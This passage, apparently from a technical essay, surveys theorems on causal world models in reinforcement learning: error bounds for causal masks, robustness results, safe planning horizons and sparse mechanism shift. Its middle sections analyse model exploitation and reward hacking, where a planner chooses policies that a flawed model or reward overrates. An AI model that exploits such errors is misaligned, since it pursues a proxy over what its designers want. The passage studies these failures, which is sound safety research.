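Theorem 4.5 extends this to the value of a policy, meaning its expected total discounted reward. It limits the gap between a policy's value in the world model and its value in the real environment:

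gap ≤ 2√2 · Rₘₐₓ · √ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ · Rₘₐₓ · Sₘₐₓ / [2(1 − γ)²] · [ n·ε꜀ + (1 + gₘₐₓ) · sₘₐₓ · N ]

In this formula, γ is the discount factor, Rₘₐₓ and Sₘₐₓ are the largest reward and state value, and n is the number of state variables. The quantity ε_π measures how far the policy departs from the one that produced the log. N is the total number of spurious inputs across all the model's predictions. The paper expresses N in terms of the density of spurious inputs, the share of all possible connections that are spurious. A correct mask makes the density zero, so the strength of the spurious correlations no longer matters.

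The bound is too loose to predict the true gap. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and Rₘₐₓ, no policy's value can exceed 10Rₘₐₓ, so the gap cannot either. But a single spurious input like the wipers adds 45Rₘₐₓ to the bound. The first term, which a mask does not affect, exceeds 10Rₘₐₓ once ε_π is above about 0.00125. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about a planner that departs noticeably from the logged behaviour, even with a perfect graph.

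Lowering an upper bound on the error also does not necessarily lower the error. If drivers always use their wipers in the rain and never otherwise, the weighting of ½ and ½ makes no errors, so the mask lowers the bound without improving any prediction. The mask improves predictions only when the agent meets a combination that is not in the log, or when its own planner creates one.

The theorems are also limited to linear models. *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, attributes spurious relations to the preferences of the policy that collected the data. In the original paper's example, a toy car keeps a constant speed v, so its velocities along the two axes satisfy vₓ² + v_y² = v², and the velocity along one axis helps predict movement along the other. The theorems do not strictly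 cover this relation because it is a circle, not a line.

The theorems also assume the true graph is known. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an algorithm has to learn it, and they leave a bound that includes errors in the graph to future work. In the example, a mask that wrongly blocked the rain as well as the wipers would make the model wrong by a full unit on every rainy day. The benefit the theorems guarantee is largest when the wipers match the rain almost perfectly, but that is also when an algorithm is least likely to work out from the log which of the two to block. Somebody who knows about cars then has to supply the graph.

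Some environments have few spurious connections to remove. Zhu and colleagues point out that in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for robot control, each of the agent's time steps covers many simulation steps. Effects spread so far in that time that nearly every variable causally affects nearly every other, so the correct mask is almost all ones. For this reason, they report results for FOCUS on only one MuJoCo task, whose graph stays sparse.

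### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a theorem about what an agent must have learned if it copes well with change. The agent makes a decision in an environment whose variables form a causal graph. The environment then changes, and the agent has to decide well without retraining. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy. If the regret is zero under every change in a large class, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that influences utility. If the regret is small, they contain enough for an approximate reconstruction.

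The theorem has several assumptions:

- The changes, which Richens and Everitt call local interventions, alter a variable without reference to any other. Examples are fixing its value, adding a constant to it, or swapping true and false. The agent must cope with such changes to any environment variable and with random mixtures of them.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the theorem also applies to agents that cope without being told.
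- The variables include every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. If driving slowly were best in all weather, a driver could be perfectly robust and know nothing about rain.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility.

The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters. For example, a variable might change the spread of an outcome but never its average, so that no decision depends on the variable.

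The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose a driver must choose a speed before seeing the road. Driving slowly scores 3 points more than driving fast on a wet road and 2 points less on a dry one. An outsider knows these payoffs and can ask what the driver would do in various circumstances, but doesn't know how rain affects roads. In fact, rain makes the road wet with probability 0.8.

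If somebody makes it rain, driving slowly gains 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 points on average, so the driver goes slowly. If somebody dries the road, driving slowly loses 2 points, so the driver goes fast. The outsider now describes a mixture, in which somebody makes it rain with probability q and otherwise dries the road. Writing p for the unknown probability that rain makes the road wet, the advantage of driving slowly is

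q · [3p − 2(1 − p)] − 2(1 − q) = 5pq − 2

The driver should therefore switch from fast to slow at q = 2/(5p). The outsider tries different values of q, finds that the driver switches at q = ½, and concludes that p is 0.8.

A second mixture, of preventing rain and wetting the road, gives the probability of a wet road without rain. If that probability is 0.1, the two probabilities differ, so there must be an arrow from rain to the road. For larger graphs, the procedure starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back through their causes.

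The outsider can estimate p less precisely when the driver is imperfect. If the driver's regret can be as large as 0.2 points, the switch may come anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, so the outsider can only place p between about 0.73 and 0.89. If the regret can be as large as 2 points, the driver could go fast in all of these mixtures, and the outsider would learn nothing. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regrets, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. The reconstructed graph may also omit weak arrows.

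They also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model, including all common causes, can find policies whose regret grows in proportion to the model's errors if it knows what has changed. This supports giving an agent a good causal model, but the proof does not compare such a model with an unrestricted one trained on the same data.

The last assumption in the list excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent acts to change its environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms products. The extended result also applies to sequences of decisions in environments that the agent only partly observes.

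### What follows for a causal restriction

The theorem concerns what an outsider can reconstruct from the agent's decisions. An agent of any design can satisfy it, so it doesn't show that designers must build causal structure into an agent to make it robust. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, criticizes the term "world model" in the paper's title for this reason. It compares the result to a theorem in economics that derives a utility function from a person's consistent bets without showing that the person has one in mind. The post also calls it unnatural for the agent to receive each change directly as an input, since a real agent has to find out about changes through sensors that are themselves part of the environment.

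The theorem also assumes that the agent is robust to changes in every variable that matters, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To judge their risks well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A delivery robot that has to adapt only to rain and darkness needs much less causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but their theorems do not establish how much.

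The theorem also does not show that every capable agent will acquire a causal model by itself, which would make a mask unnecessary. It assumes an agent that is already robust and does not show that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee that an agent will learn it. If the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them or become robust in this sense. For example, an agent trained on the rainy log might drive very well in all the conditions it has met and still expect the wipers to slow the car.

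Competence at many goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with many environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a single, fully observed environment that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. Compared with the best possible agent, its chance of success is lower by at most a fraction δ. They prove that its policy determines every transition probability P to within

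√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = ½, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need to learn any transition probabilities.

Even the agent with long-term goals may predict rare events poorly. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the same formula allows an error of about 0.006, six times that probability. The theorem therefore does not rule out an agent that assigns the accident a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited goals or imperfect success need not learn all low-probability transitions, and those may be the ones that matter most for safety.

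They also show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment without knowing how variables at the same time step affect one another. This gap matters less for the masks in the wiper example, where every arrow runs from one step to the next. In an exact transition model for every state and action, changing the wipers while holding everything else fixed never changes the next speed, so a designer could read the mask from the model. An agent competent enough to have such a model would therefore gain no accuracy from the restriction.

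### When an unrestricted model is enough

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) proves that if an agent observes everything that influenced an action, the probability of an outcome given that action is the same as when somebody imposes the action. An agent that learns from its own exploration usually meets this condition, because its policy can respond only to what it observes. It can therefore learn the effects of its actions from ordinary conditional probabilities, without a causal graph.

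The proof is short. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(outcome | state, action) = P(outcome, state, action) / P(state, action)

The numerator and denominator both contain the probability that the agent takes this action in this state. If the state includes every cause of the action, this factor is the same in both and cancels. An intervention replaces the factor with 1, so the ratio is the same with or without the intervention.

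Schulte and Poupart use a ball game to show what happens when a cause is hidden. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores if the goalkeeper is unhealthy, which happens half the time. Half of all players are healthy, and an unhealthy player never scores. A coach who cannot observe players' health sees that half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach orders any player near the goal to shoot, the chance of scoring is only ¼, because half of those players are unhealthy. Players know their own health, so for a healthy player near the goal, the chance of scoring is ½ whether the player chooses to shoot or is ordered to.

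The risk is therefore greatest when an agent learns from a log of someone else's actions. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) gives the example of drivers who brake when they see the tail lights of the car ahead, while the training data come from a drone that does not record tail lights. The paper's practical test for the condition is whether the learning agent could itself carry out the policy that produced the data. An agent that learns Go from records of expert games passes, because both players see the whole board. The coach fails, because it could not follow the rule for shooting, which depends on health.

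A causal mask does not solve the coach's problem, because the variable that explains both the shot and the goal is missing from the data and blocking inputs cannot recover it. Schulte and Poupart describe other methods for this case, which use a causal model to reason about the hidden variable. They also identify one kind of question that needs a causal model even when the agent learns from its own experience, such as whether a player who shot and missed would have done better to pass. An accident investigator might ask such a question, but a planner choosing its next action does not need to.

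Their equality also does not help if the agent has never taken the action in that state, because the factor that should cancel is then zero and the ratio is zero divided by zero. The rainy log, for example, has no dry days with the wipers on, and rewriting the problem in causal terms does not supply the missing data. A correct mask does help, because it lets the model use dry days with the wipers off.

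This problem grows quickly as variables are added. Twenty true-or-false variables have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a log of 100,000 moments covers less than a tenth of them. If each variable has only three causes, a correctly masked mechanism has eight combinations to learn, and the log may contain thousands of examples of each. Neural networks can often predict well for combinations they have not seen, so masking helps them less than it would help a model that only looked up past cases. How well they predict unseen combinations depends on the network and the data, and none of these theorems measures it.

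## Proofs about model exploitation

Error bounds limit how far a world model's estimate of a policy's value can be from the true value, but an error misleads the planner only if it changes the ranking of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines model exploitation as a reversal of that ranking.

Suppose a planner can take a sure reward of 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Its model has learned a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4, so the planner chooses the gamble and earns 0.4 on average instead of 0.5.

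In general, let J(π) be the value of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its value in the world model. The model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In the example, π is the sure reward and π′ is the gamble. If the model had learned a probability of 0.1, its error would have been larger but harmless, because the model would still have ranked the sure reward first.

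A model in which every policy has the same value contains no reversals, because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but it is useless for planning. The paper calls such a model trivial. It shows that, for most sets of policies, any non-trivial model that orders the policies differently from reality must contain a reversal. Such a model cannot differ from reality only by treating some policies as tied when one is really better.

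### Why a reversal almost always exists

The proof is easiest when policies can be non-stationary, meaning that their rule for choosing actions can change over time. The argument comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which applies it to reward functions. If a non-trivial model contains no reversals, some policy is the best both in the model and in reality, and another is the worst in both. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises linearly from the lowest possible value to the highest.

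If another policy is worth as much as the mixture with λ = 0.3 in reality, but as much as the mixture with λ = 0.7 in the model, then the mixture with λ = 0.5 is better than this policy in reality and worse in the model, which is a reversal. A model without reversals must therefore give every policy the same λ as in reality, so it ranks all policies correctly.

This proof fails for stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent in a hallway. If it tosses a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right", it walks to one end. A stationary policy can only toss the coin again at every step, which makes the agent wander back and forth. They found a different proof for reward functions, using the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards. But value is not linear in the transition probabilities,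 because the probabilities at successive steps multiply, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* needed a new argument.

The new argument uses small changes to a policy. A stationary policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state, and its value changes smoothly with them. If some small change raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality, then moving the policy slightly in that direction and slightly in the opposite direction gives two policies that form a reversal.

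For example, suppose that raising the probability of braking before a bend by 0.01 adds 0.10 to a policy's value, both in reality and in the model. Raising the probability of switching on the wipers by 0.01 adds nothing in reality but 0.05 in the model. The planner can then lower the probability of braking by 0.01 and raise the probability of using the wipers by 0.03, which increases the predicted value by 0.05 but reduces the real value by 0.10.

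A change of this kind always exists unless the direction of steepest improvement, called the gradient, is the same in the model as in reality. The proof handles that exception using the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. If a relation between such functions holds throughout a small region, it holds everywhere. So if the gradients point the same way for all policies in some region, they do so for all stationary policies, and the model must then rank every policy correctly.

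The resulting theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. On such a set, every model is exploitable unless it is trivial or ranks all the policies in the order of their true values. The theorem applies to the set of all stationary policies and to the set of policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, however small. Limiting a planner to good policies therefore does not avoid the problem, and neither does limiting it to policies that take the same action nearly every time in a given state.

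The theorem does not establish how large the reversal is or whether a planner will ever encounter it. If three policies have true values of 3, 2 and 1 and the model assigns them values of 3, 1 and 2, the model is exploitable, but the planner still chooses the best policy. Skalse and colleagues similarly warn that a reward that is hackable under their definition is far from certain to lead to hacking.

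An exploitable model can also be useful in practice. In *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems*, Alagharu, Pu and colleagues (2026) used a learned model of how things like epidemics and rumours spread to help a coding agent design algorithms, such as ones for choosing whom to vaccinate. The algorithms matched or beat the best reported ones in 138 of 141 settings. But Alagharu and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the next step accurately may still rank algorithms incorrectly over many steps.

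### Planners that compare a short list of policies

Many planners, including Madapathi's, compare only a few plans. The theorem does not apply to them, because a finite list of policies contains no open set. For reward functions, a finite list brings a guarantee. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, that reward never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. If it counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both other rooms.

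The good result for the attic and the bedroom depends on the list being finite. If the robot may also act at random, the same reward ranks cleaning the attic half the time above always cleaning the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial reward function that orders the policies differently but never reverses two of them. (The 2026 paper adds a minor condition missing from the original theorem.)

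World models have no such guarantee. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample with two states, two actions and a reward of 1 whenever the action matches the state. One policy always matches, another never does, and a third always takes the first action. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the first policy is worth 10, the second is worth 0, and the third is worth between 0.5 and 9.5, whatever the transition probabilities. The three policies therefore have the same ranking under every possible model, so there is no model whose ranking differs from the real one without reversing any two policies.

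This counterexample rules out a general theorem, but it does not show that short lists are dangerous, because exploitation is impossible in it. The gamble shows that two policies are enough for a reversal. A planner with a short list can still rely on a simple check. If the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most B, the model cannot rank two policies in the wrong order when their real values differ by 2B or more.

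### The safe horizon

Since a designer may not care about tiny reversals, the paper also defines a relaxed version. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies such that

J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε

In the gamble, both differences are 0.1, so the model is ε-exploitable for any ε below 0.1 but not for larger ones.

Under this definition, a sufficiently accurate model is safe for an agent that does not plan too far ahead. The paper measures how far ahead an agent plans by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as

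1/(1 − γ) ≤ H(ε, δ) = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon H is ½ · (2 + √400) = 11 steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 is within this limit, and one with γ = 0.99 is far outside it.

| Misplaced probability δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 0.0025 | 21 | 6.9 |

Reducing δ to a quarter of its value roughly doubles the horizon. The paper gives √(ε/δ) as a simpler, slightly stricter limit, which allows 10 steps instead of 11 in the example.

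The theorem builds on the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how much a policy's value can differ between a model and reality. Older versions add the full error δ again at every step, as if a model could misplace more than all of the probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the predicted and real distributions of states overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so with δ = 0.01 at least 37% is left after 100 steps. If the rewards are known, this limits the error in any policy's value to

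B = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the older bound is 495, although no policy can have a value above 100. The new bound is about 83.

For an ε-exploitable model, adding the two inequalities in the definition shows that its errors on the two policies sum to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so B must be greater than ε. The safe horizon is therefore the effective horizon at which B equals ε.

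No formula that uses only δ can give a tighter bound. In the paper's worst case, one action is safe and the other leads with probability δ to a dead end with no further reward. The model swaps the two actions, so both differences in the definition equal B.

Most models are less exploitable than this worst case. In one of the paper's examples with γ = 0.9, δ is 0.81 and the largest reversal is 0.66, while the theorem allows up to 8.79. In another, δ is 0.64 and the largest reversal is 4.35, while the theorem allows up to 8.52. The theorem's limit is far too high for the first model, and it is lower for the second model even though that model is more exploitable.

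### The link to reward hacking

The paper also proves that any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose π is better than π′ in the real environment but worse in the model. Consider a second reward function that assigns to each state and action the expected discounted number of times π′ visits it in the real environment, minus the same quantity for π. This function ranks π′ above π even when the transition probabilities are correct. The proof shows that such a reward function exists, but not that the designer's own reward function is wrong.

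Reward hacking does not imply that model exploitation is possible. Suppose a designer wants an agent to press a red button, but the agent is rewarded for pressing a green one. There is reward hacking here, but model exploitation is impossible because the reward depends only on the action, so the planner ranks the policies identically under every world model.

### What a correct causal graph changes

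The definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies to any transition model, so we can infer from it what a causal restriction can do about reversals, although the paper does not discuss causal graphs.

A correct graph does not prevent the error in the gamble. The graph has one arrow, from the choice to the payoff, and the mask correctly keeps it. The error is in the learned mechanism, which puts the probability of success at 0.6 instead of 0.4. Such errors are common when data are scarce. If the model estimates the probability from ten past attempts, there is a 17% chance that at least six succeeded, which makes the gamble look better than the sure reward. With ten such gambles, each tried ten times, the chance that at least one looks better is 84%. The planner will then pick a gamble over the sure reward, because it selects the option with the highest predicted payoff, which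 tends to be the most overrated one.

More data about the mechanism would help. After 100 attempts, the chance that a single gamble looks better than the sure reward is below 2%. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) call exploitation "essentially unavoidable" for imperfect models but say that in practice it concentrates where the model is most uncertain. Their method looks for those places and corrects the model using judgments about which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 such judgments raised the model's prediction accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. The method needs no causal graph, and the maze experiment measured prediction errors and uncertainty, not a planner's choices.

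A correct graph removes reversals that run through a spurious variable. Suppose a car on a dry road must slow by 5 km/h before a bend. The agent loses 10 points for taking the bend too fast, 1 for braking and none for using the wipers. Braking is therefore worth −1, and using the wipers is worth −10 because the car still takes the bend too fast. A model that predicts the wipers will slow the car by 5 km/h values them at 0 and ranks them above braking. A correct graph has no link from the wipers to speed, so a model restricted to it values the wipers at −10 and ranks braking first.

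The mask can also make the remaining mechanisms more accurate. Suppose the log contains 10,240 attempts at the gamble, each recorded with ten irrelevant true-or-false readings, such as whether the wipers are on. The readings have 1,024 possible combinations. A model that looks up past cases separately for each combination has about ten attempts per combination, and it will wrongly rank the gamble first for about 170 combinations. A masked model leaves out the readings, so it uses all 10,240 attempts together and will almost certainly rank the sure reward first. The mask would improve a neural network's accuracy less.

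In *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) prove a more general result for agents that know the graph. The reward such an agent loses while learning depends on the size of the separate mechanisms, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states of the whole system. Their example is a production line where each machine is affected only by its neighbours. They also show that the error of the whole transition model is at most the sum of the errors of its mechanisms.

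If ten mechanisms each misplace at most 0.001 of the probability, δ is at most 0.01 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is at least 11 steps. If a correct mask cuts each mechanism's true-or-false inputs from seven to three, the number of input combinations falls from 128 to 8, so each combination has 16 times as many examples on average. Statistical errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so δ would fall to about 0.0025 and the safe horizon would rise to about 21 steps.

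An incorrect mask that blocks a real cause has the opposite effect and limits the safe horizon permanently, however much data the model gets.

A model with a correct graph and perfect mechanisms can still be wrong if it draws the noise for each variable separately. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) proves that the error of such a model is at most the sum of the separate errors plus a term for correlations it cannot represent. Suppose a gust of wind makes two cars swerve together in 10% of steps, and the model has no variable for wind. It correctly predicts a 10% chance that each car swerves, but only a 1% chance that both do. It misplaces 0.18 of the probability, which reduces the safe horizon for ε = 1 to 3.4 steps.

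Knowing exactly what an action does is also only a partial remedy. The network model of Alagharu and colleagues applies each intervention exactly, for instance by deleting a connection, and learns only how the epidemic or rumour spreads afterwards. They prove that this removes one source of error from their bound, but errors in the learned model of the spread remain.

If the graph is correct, the mask therefore removes reversals through spurious variables, and it often makes the remaining errors smaller and the safe horizon longer. But a masked model with an imperfect mechanism can still be exploited, because the theorem about open sets applies to it too, unless its errors happen to leave the order of all policies unchanged.

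It may also be impossible to establish how long the safe horizon is for a complex system. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams of agents in world models that predicted costs, such as units lost in a StarCraft battle, and tried to bound the gap between predicted and real costs over 14 steps. Any δ above 0.16 would have made their bound larger than the greatest possible gap, and they could not show from their data that δ was even below 1. When they measured the gap directly, the model had underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs. In one StarCraft battle and one robot task, it underestimated the cost by about a third.

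## Arguments about how a causal model handles the unknown

The safe horizon depends on how accurate the world model is where the agent acts, and a change in the environment after training can make an accurate model inaccurate without warning. One argument for a causal restriction is that it helps in this case. If each mechanism in the model describes a separate process in the world, a change should make only a few mechanisms predict badly while the rest stay accurate. The agent can then tell from the errors which part of its model has failed, stop relying on that part, and act cautiously or hand the decision to a person.

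The idea of separate mechanisms comes from research on efficient learning. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent in a new environment may need to adapt only a few modules of its model, and would therefore need fewer examples. The steps about distrust and caution go beyond the paper's claims.

One test case is a simple vehicle whose causal graph has speed and braking determine the stopping distance. The mechanism is d = v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the deceleration under full braking. The designer knows that brakes wear out, so the model treats b as uncertain. The graph has no variable for the road surface because nobody thought of ice.

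| Condition | Deceleration at full braking | Stopping distance from 72 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Good brakes, dry road | 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| Worn brakes, dry road | 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| Ice | 1 m/s² | 200 m |

Worn brakes are a known unknown for this vehicle, and ice is an unknown unknown.

### Why a change should upset few mechanisms

Schölkopf and colleagues start from the principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms, under which changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. From this principle they infer the Sparse Mechanism Shift hypothesis, that small changes in the data usually affect only a few mechanisms.

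*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a reason to expect that a change will usually affect only one mechanism at a time. In its example, a child chooses where a ball starts, and a light barrier measures the ball's speed. Replacing the child changes the starting positions, and moving the light barrier changes how the measured speed depends on them. Some other changes to the data would require replacing the child and moving the barrier at the same time, in precisely matched ways, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

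The benefit depends on describing the system from cause to effect. Suppose a fleet of vehicles ages, and the share with worn brakes rises from 10% to 40%.

| Quantity | Young fleet | Old fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes | 10% | 40% |
| Long stop, if the brakes are worn | 90% | 90% |
| Long stop, if the brakes are good | 10% | 10% |
| Long stop, over the whole fleet | 18% | 42% |
| Worn brakes, if the stop was long | 50% | 86% |
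| Worn brakes, if the stop was short | 1% | 7% |

The first three rows describe the fleet causally, and only one number changes. The last three give the same information in the reverse direction, and all of them change. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this one of the main arguments for the efficiency of causal modelling.

The contrast is weaker for world models, because even an unrestricted one predicts forwards in time. An unrestricted model is more fragile than a masked one only because it uses spurious inputs. For example, if it uses the wipers to predict speed, a fault in the wiper control disrupts its predictions of speed as well as its predictions of the wipers.

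The hypothesis also describes what usually happens after small changes, and researchers often assume it instead of testing it. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds it into a statistical model by giving a change in any given mechanism a low prior probability. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses it to choose between graphs, selecting the one under which the fewest conditional distributions change between environments. For the ageing fleet, one distribution changes under the causal graph and two change under the reversed graph. The method finds the right graph only if the real changes were sparse.

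### Worn brakes

The argument works well for the brakes. Before there is any evidence of wear, the model allows the braking deceleration b to be anywhere between 5 and 8 m/s², so a cautious planner travelling at 72 km/h leaves a gap of 40 metres. If stopping from that speed then takes 32 metres, the agent can work out that b is 6.25 m/s². Its predictions about steering and fuel are still accurate, so it has no reason to change them.

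An unrestricted model that predicts each variable separately would also show which prediction had failed. The causal graph helps the agent find out why, because it limits the possible causes to a few inputs. A more detailed graph would narrow them further. If it had separate nodes for the pedal, the brake fluid and the pads, the agent could distinguish a leak from wear, which it cannot do with this vehicle's graph.

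Tracing an error to a particular variable is of little use if the variables are latent factors that don't correspond to anything identifiable. Madapathi measured how planners act and defer in synthetic worlds, and found that treating actions as interventions on a latent space did harm because the learned factors did not match what the actions changed.

### Ice

Suppose the training log contains no ice, and stopping distances on dry roads vary with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The vehicle's first stop on ice takes 200 metres. The prediction error is very large and appears in the right mechanism, but the only adjustable quantity in that mechanism is brake strength.

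If the agent began by thinking good and worn brakes equally likely, Bayes' rule now gives odds of about 10¹²¹ to 1 that they are worn. Both explanations fit very badly, but the odds depend only on which fits better, and the observed 200 metres is closer to the 40 expected with worn brakes than to the 25 expected with good ones. The agent becomes almost certain that the brakes are worn, which is false, and predicts that the next stop will take 40 metres.

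A separate check on whether the best explanation fits the data would reveal the problem, since the stop was 53 standard deviations longer than expected with worn brakes. The agent could then distrust the mechanism, but by then the vehicle has slid 200 metres.

Knowing where the error is can also give false confidence in the rest of the model. An agent that has stopped trusting its brakes might steer around an obstacle instead, because its predictions about steering have been accurate so far. But ice reduces the grip needed for steering too. In a complete graph, with arrows from the road surface to stopping and steering, ice would change only the road surface, and both mechanisms would respond to it as usual. If the graph omits the road surface, every mechanism that depends on grip seems to break at once. The hypothesis of sparse change therefore does not carry over from the real world to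 a graph with a missing variable.

However, simultaneous failures can be a clue that the model is missing something. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that if the noise terms of different variables are dependent, the model lacks a common cause of those variables. If a driving agent's model omits ice, for example, long stops and steering failures will coincide far more often than the model predicts. An agent that had survived several such coincidences could be fairly sure that something was missing, but it wouldn't know what. If ice affected only the stopping distance, there would be no such clue.

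A few icy stops in the training log can make the alarm less sensitive than if there were none. Suppose 10 of 1,000 stops were on ice and the rest were on dry roads with good brakes. The model has no variable to explain the ten, so they go into its noise term. Its average stopping distance rises only to about 27 metres, but the standard deviation rises from 3 metres to almost 18. An alarm set at three standard deviations would then not go off for any stop shorter than about 80 metres, so it would miss the worn brakes it would easily have caught before.

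If the model uses normally distributed noise, its estimated chance of a stop longer than 100 metres is about 1 in 60,000. In the log, 1 in 100 stops were that long, and on ice such a stop is certain. A more flexible noise distribution could reproduce the 1 in 100, but the estimate would be the same in frost as in warm weather. A graph that changes with the context would help only if the agent had already learned a context for ice.

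### What a fixed graph rules out

The main objection to the argument is that a fixed graph excludes possibilities before the agent has any evidence about them. A Bayesian agent weights the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the data under that hypothesis, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero no matter what the agent observes. A mask assigns zero probability to every world in which a blocked input matters, and leaving out a variable does the same to every world in which that variable matters separately.

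Suppose the vehicle has a thermometer, but the designer drew no arrow from temperature to stopping distance. An unrestricted model could treat a freezing temperature as a sign of ice, but the masked model could not. The designer may have omitted the arrow because cold affects braking only by way of ice. That is correct if the graph includes ice, but if it doesn't, temperature has to be drawn as a direct cause of stopping distance. Whether a mask is correct therefore depends on which variables the model contains, and Schölkopf and colleagues note that the choice of variables to measure already encodes a good deal of prior knowledge.

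The mask is both useful and risky because it rules out connections in advance. The agent does not have to disprove thousands of false connections with limited data, but it also cannot learn a real connection that the mask omits. One compromise is to treat omitted connections as improbable rather than impossible, so that enough evidence can restore them. The agent would still need some way to discover missing variables.

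### Agents that revise their own graph

Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, built an agent that can add variables, actions and arrows, and revise its reward function. In their example, a barley farmer picks good seeds and fertiliser, but the crop still comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer had no concept of the fungus or the fungicide and was unlikely to discover them by planting more barley.

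Their agent treats contradictions as evidence that its list of variables is incomplete. If every variable it knows has the same value on two occasions but the rewards differ, it asks an expert what else matters. If the expert recommends one action on one occasion and the opposite on another, and the agent can see no difference between the two occasions, it asks what was different. The expert introduces at most one new term at a time. The agent gives each possible arrow to or from a new variable a low initial probability (0.1 in the main experiments) and adjusts it as data come in.

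Comparing rewards would probably not reveal the ice. If the reward depends on how far the vehicle slid, and the agent records that distance, equal distances always bring equal rewards. The agent would attribute the unusually long stops to chance under its existing graph. Conflicting advice would work better. If an instructor recommends braking 30 metres before a junction on one day and 200 metres before it on another, at the same speed, the agent would ask what had changed and learn that the road was icy.

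Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten random decision problems, each with 21 true-or-false variables. The agent started with only two of these variables and received 3,000 pieces of evidence. They compared it with an agent that kept its original variables and arrows throughout, and with one that knew all the variables from the start but not the arrows or rewards. The table shows how much reward each agent could expect to lose per decision, relative to the best policy, when learning ended. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50.

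| Agent | Loss on its best problem | Loss on its worst problem |
|---|---|---|
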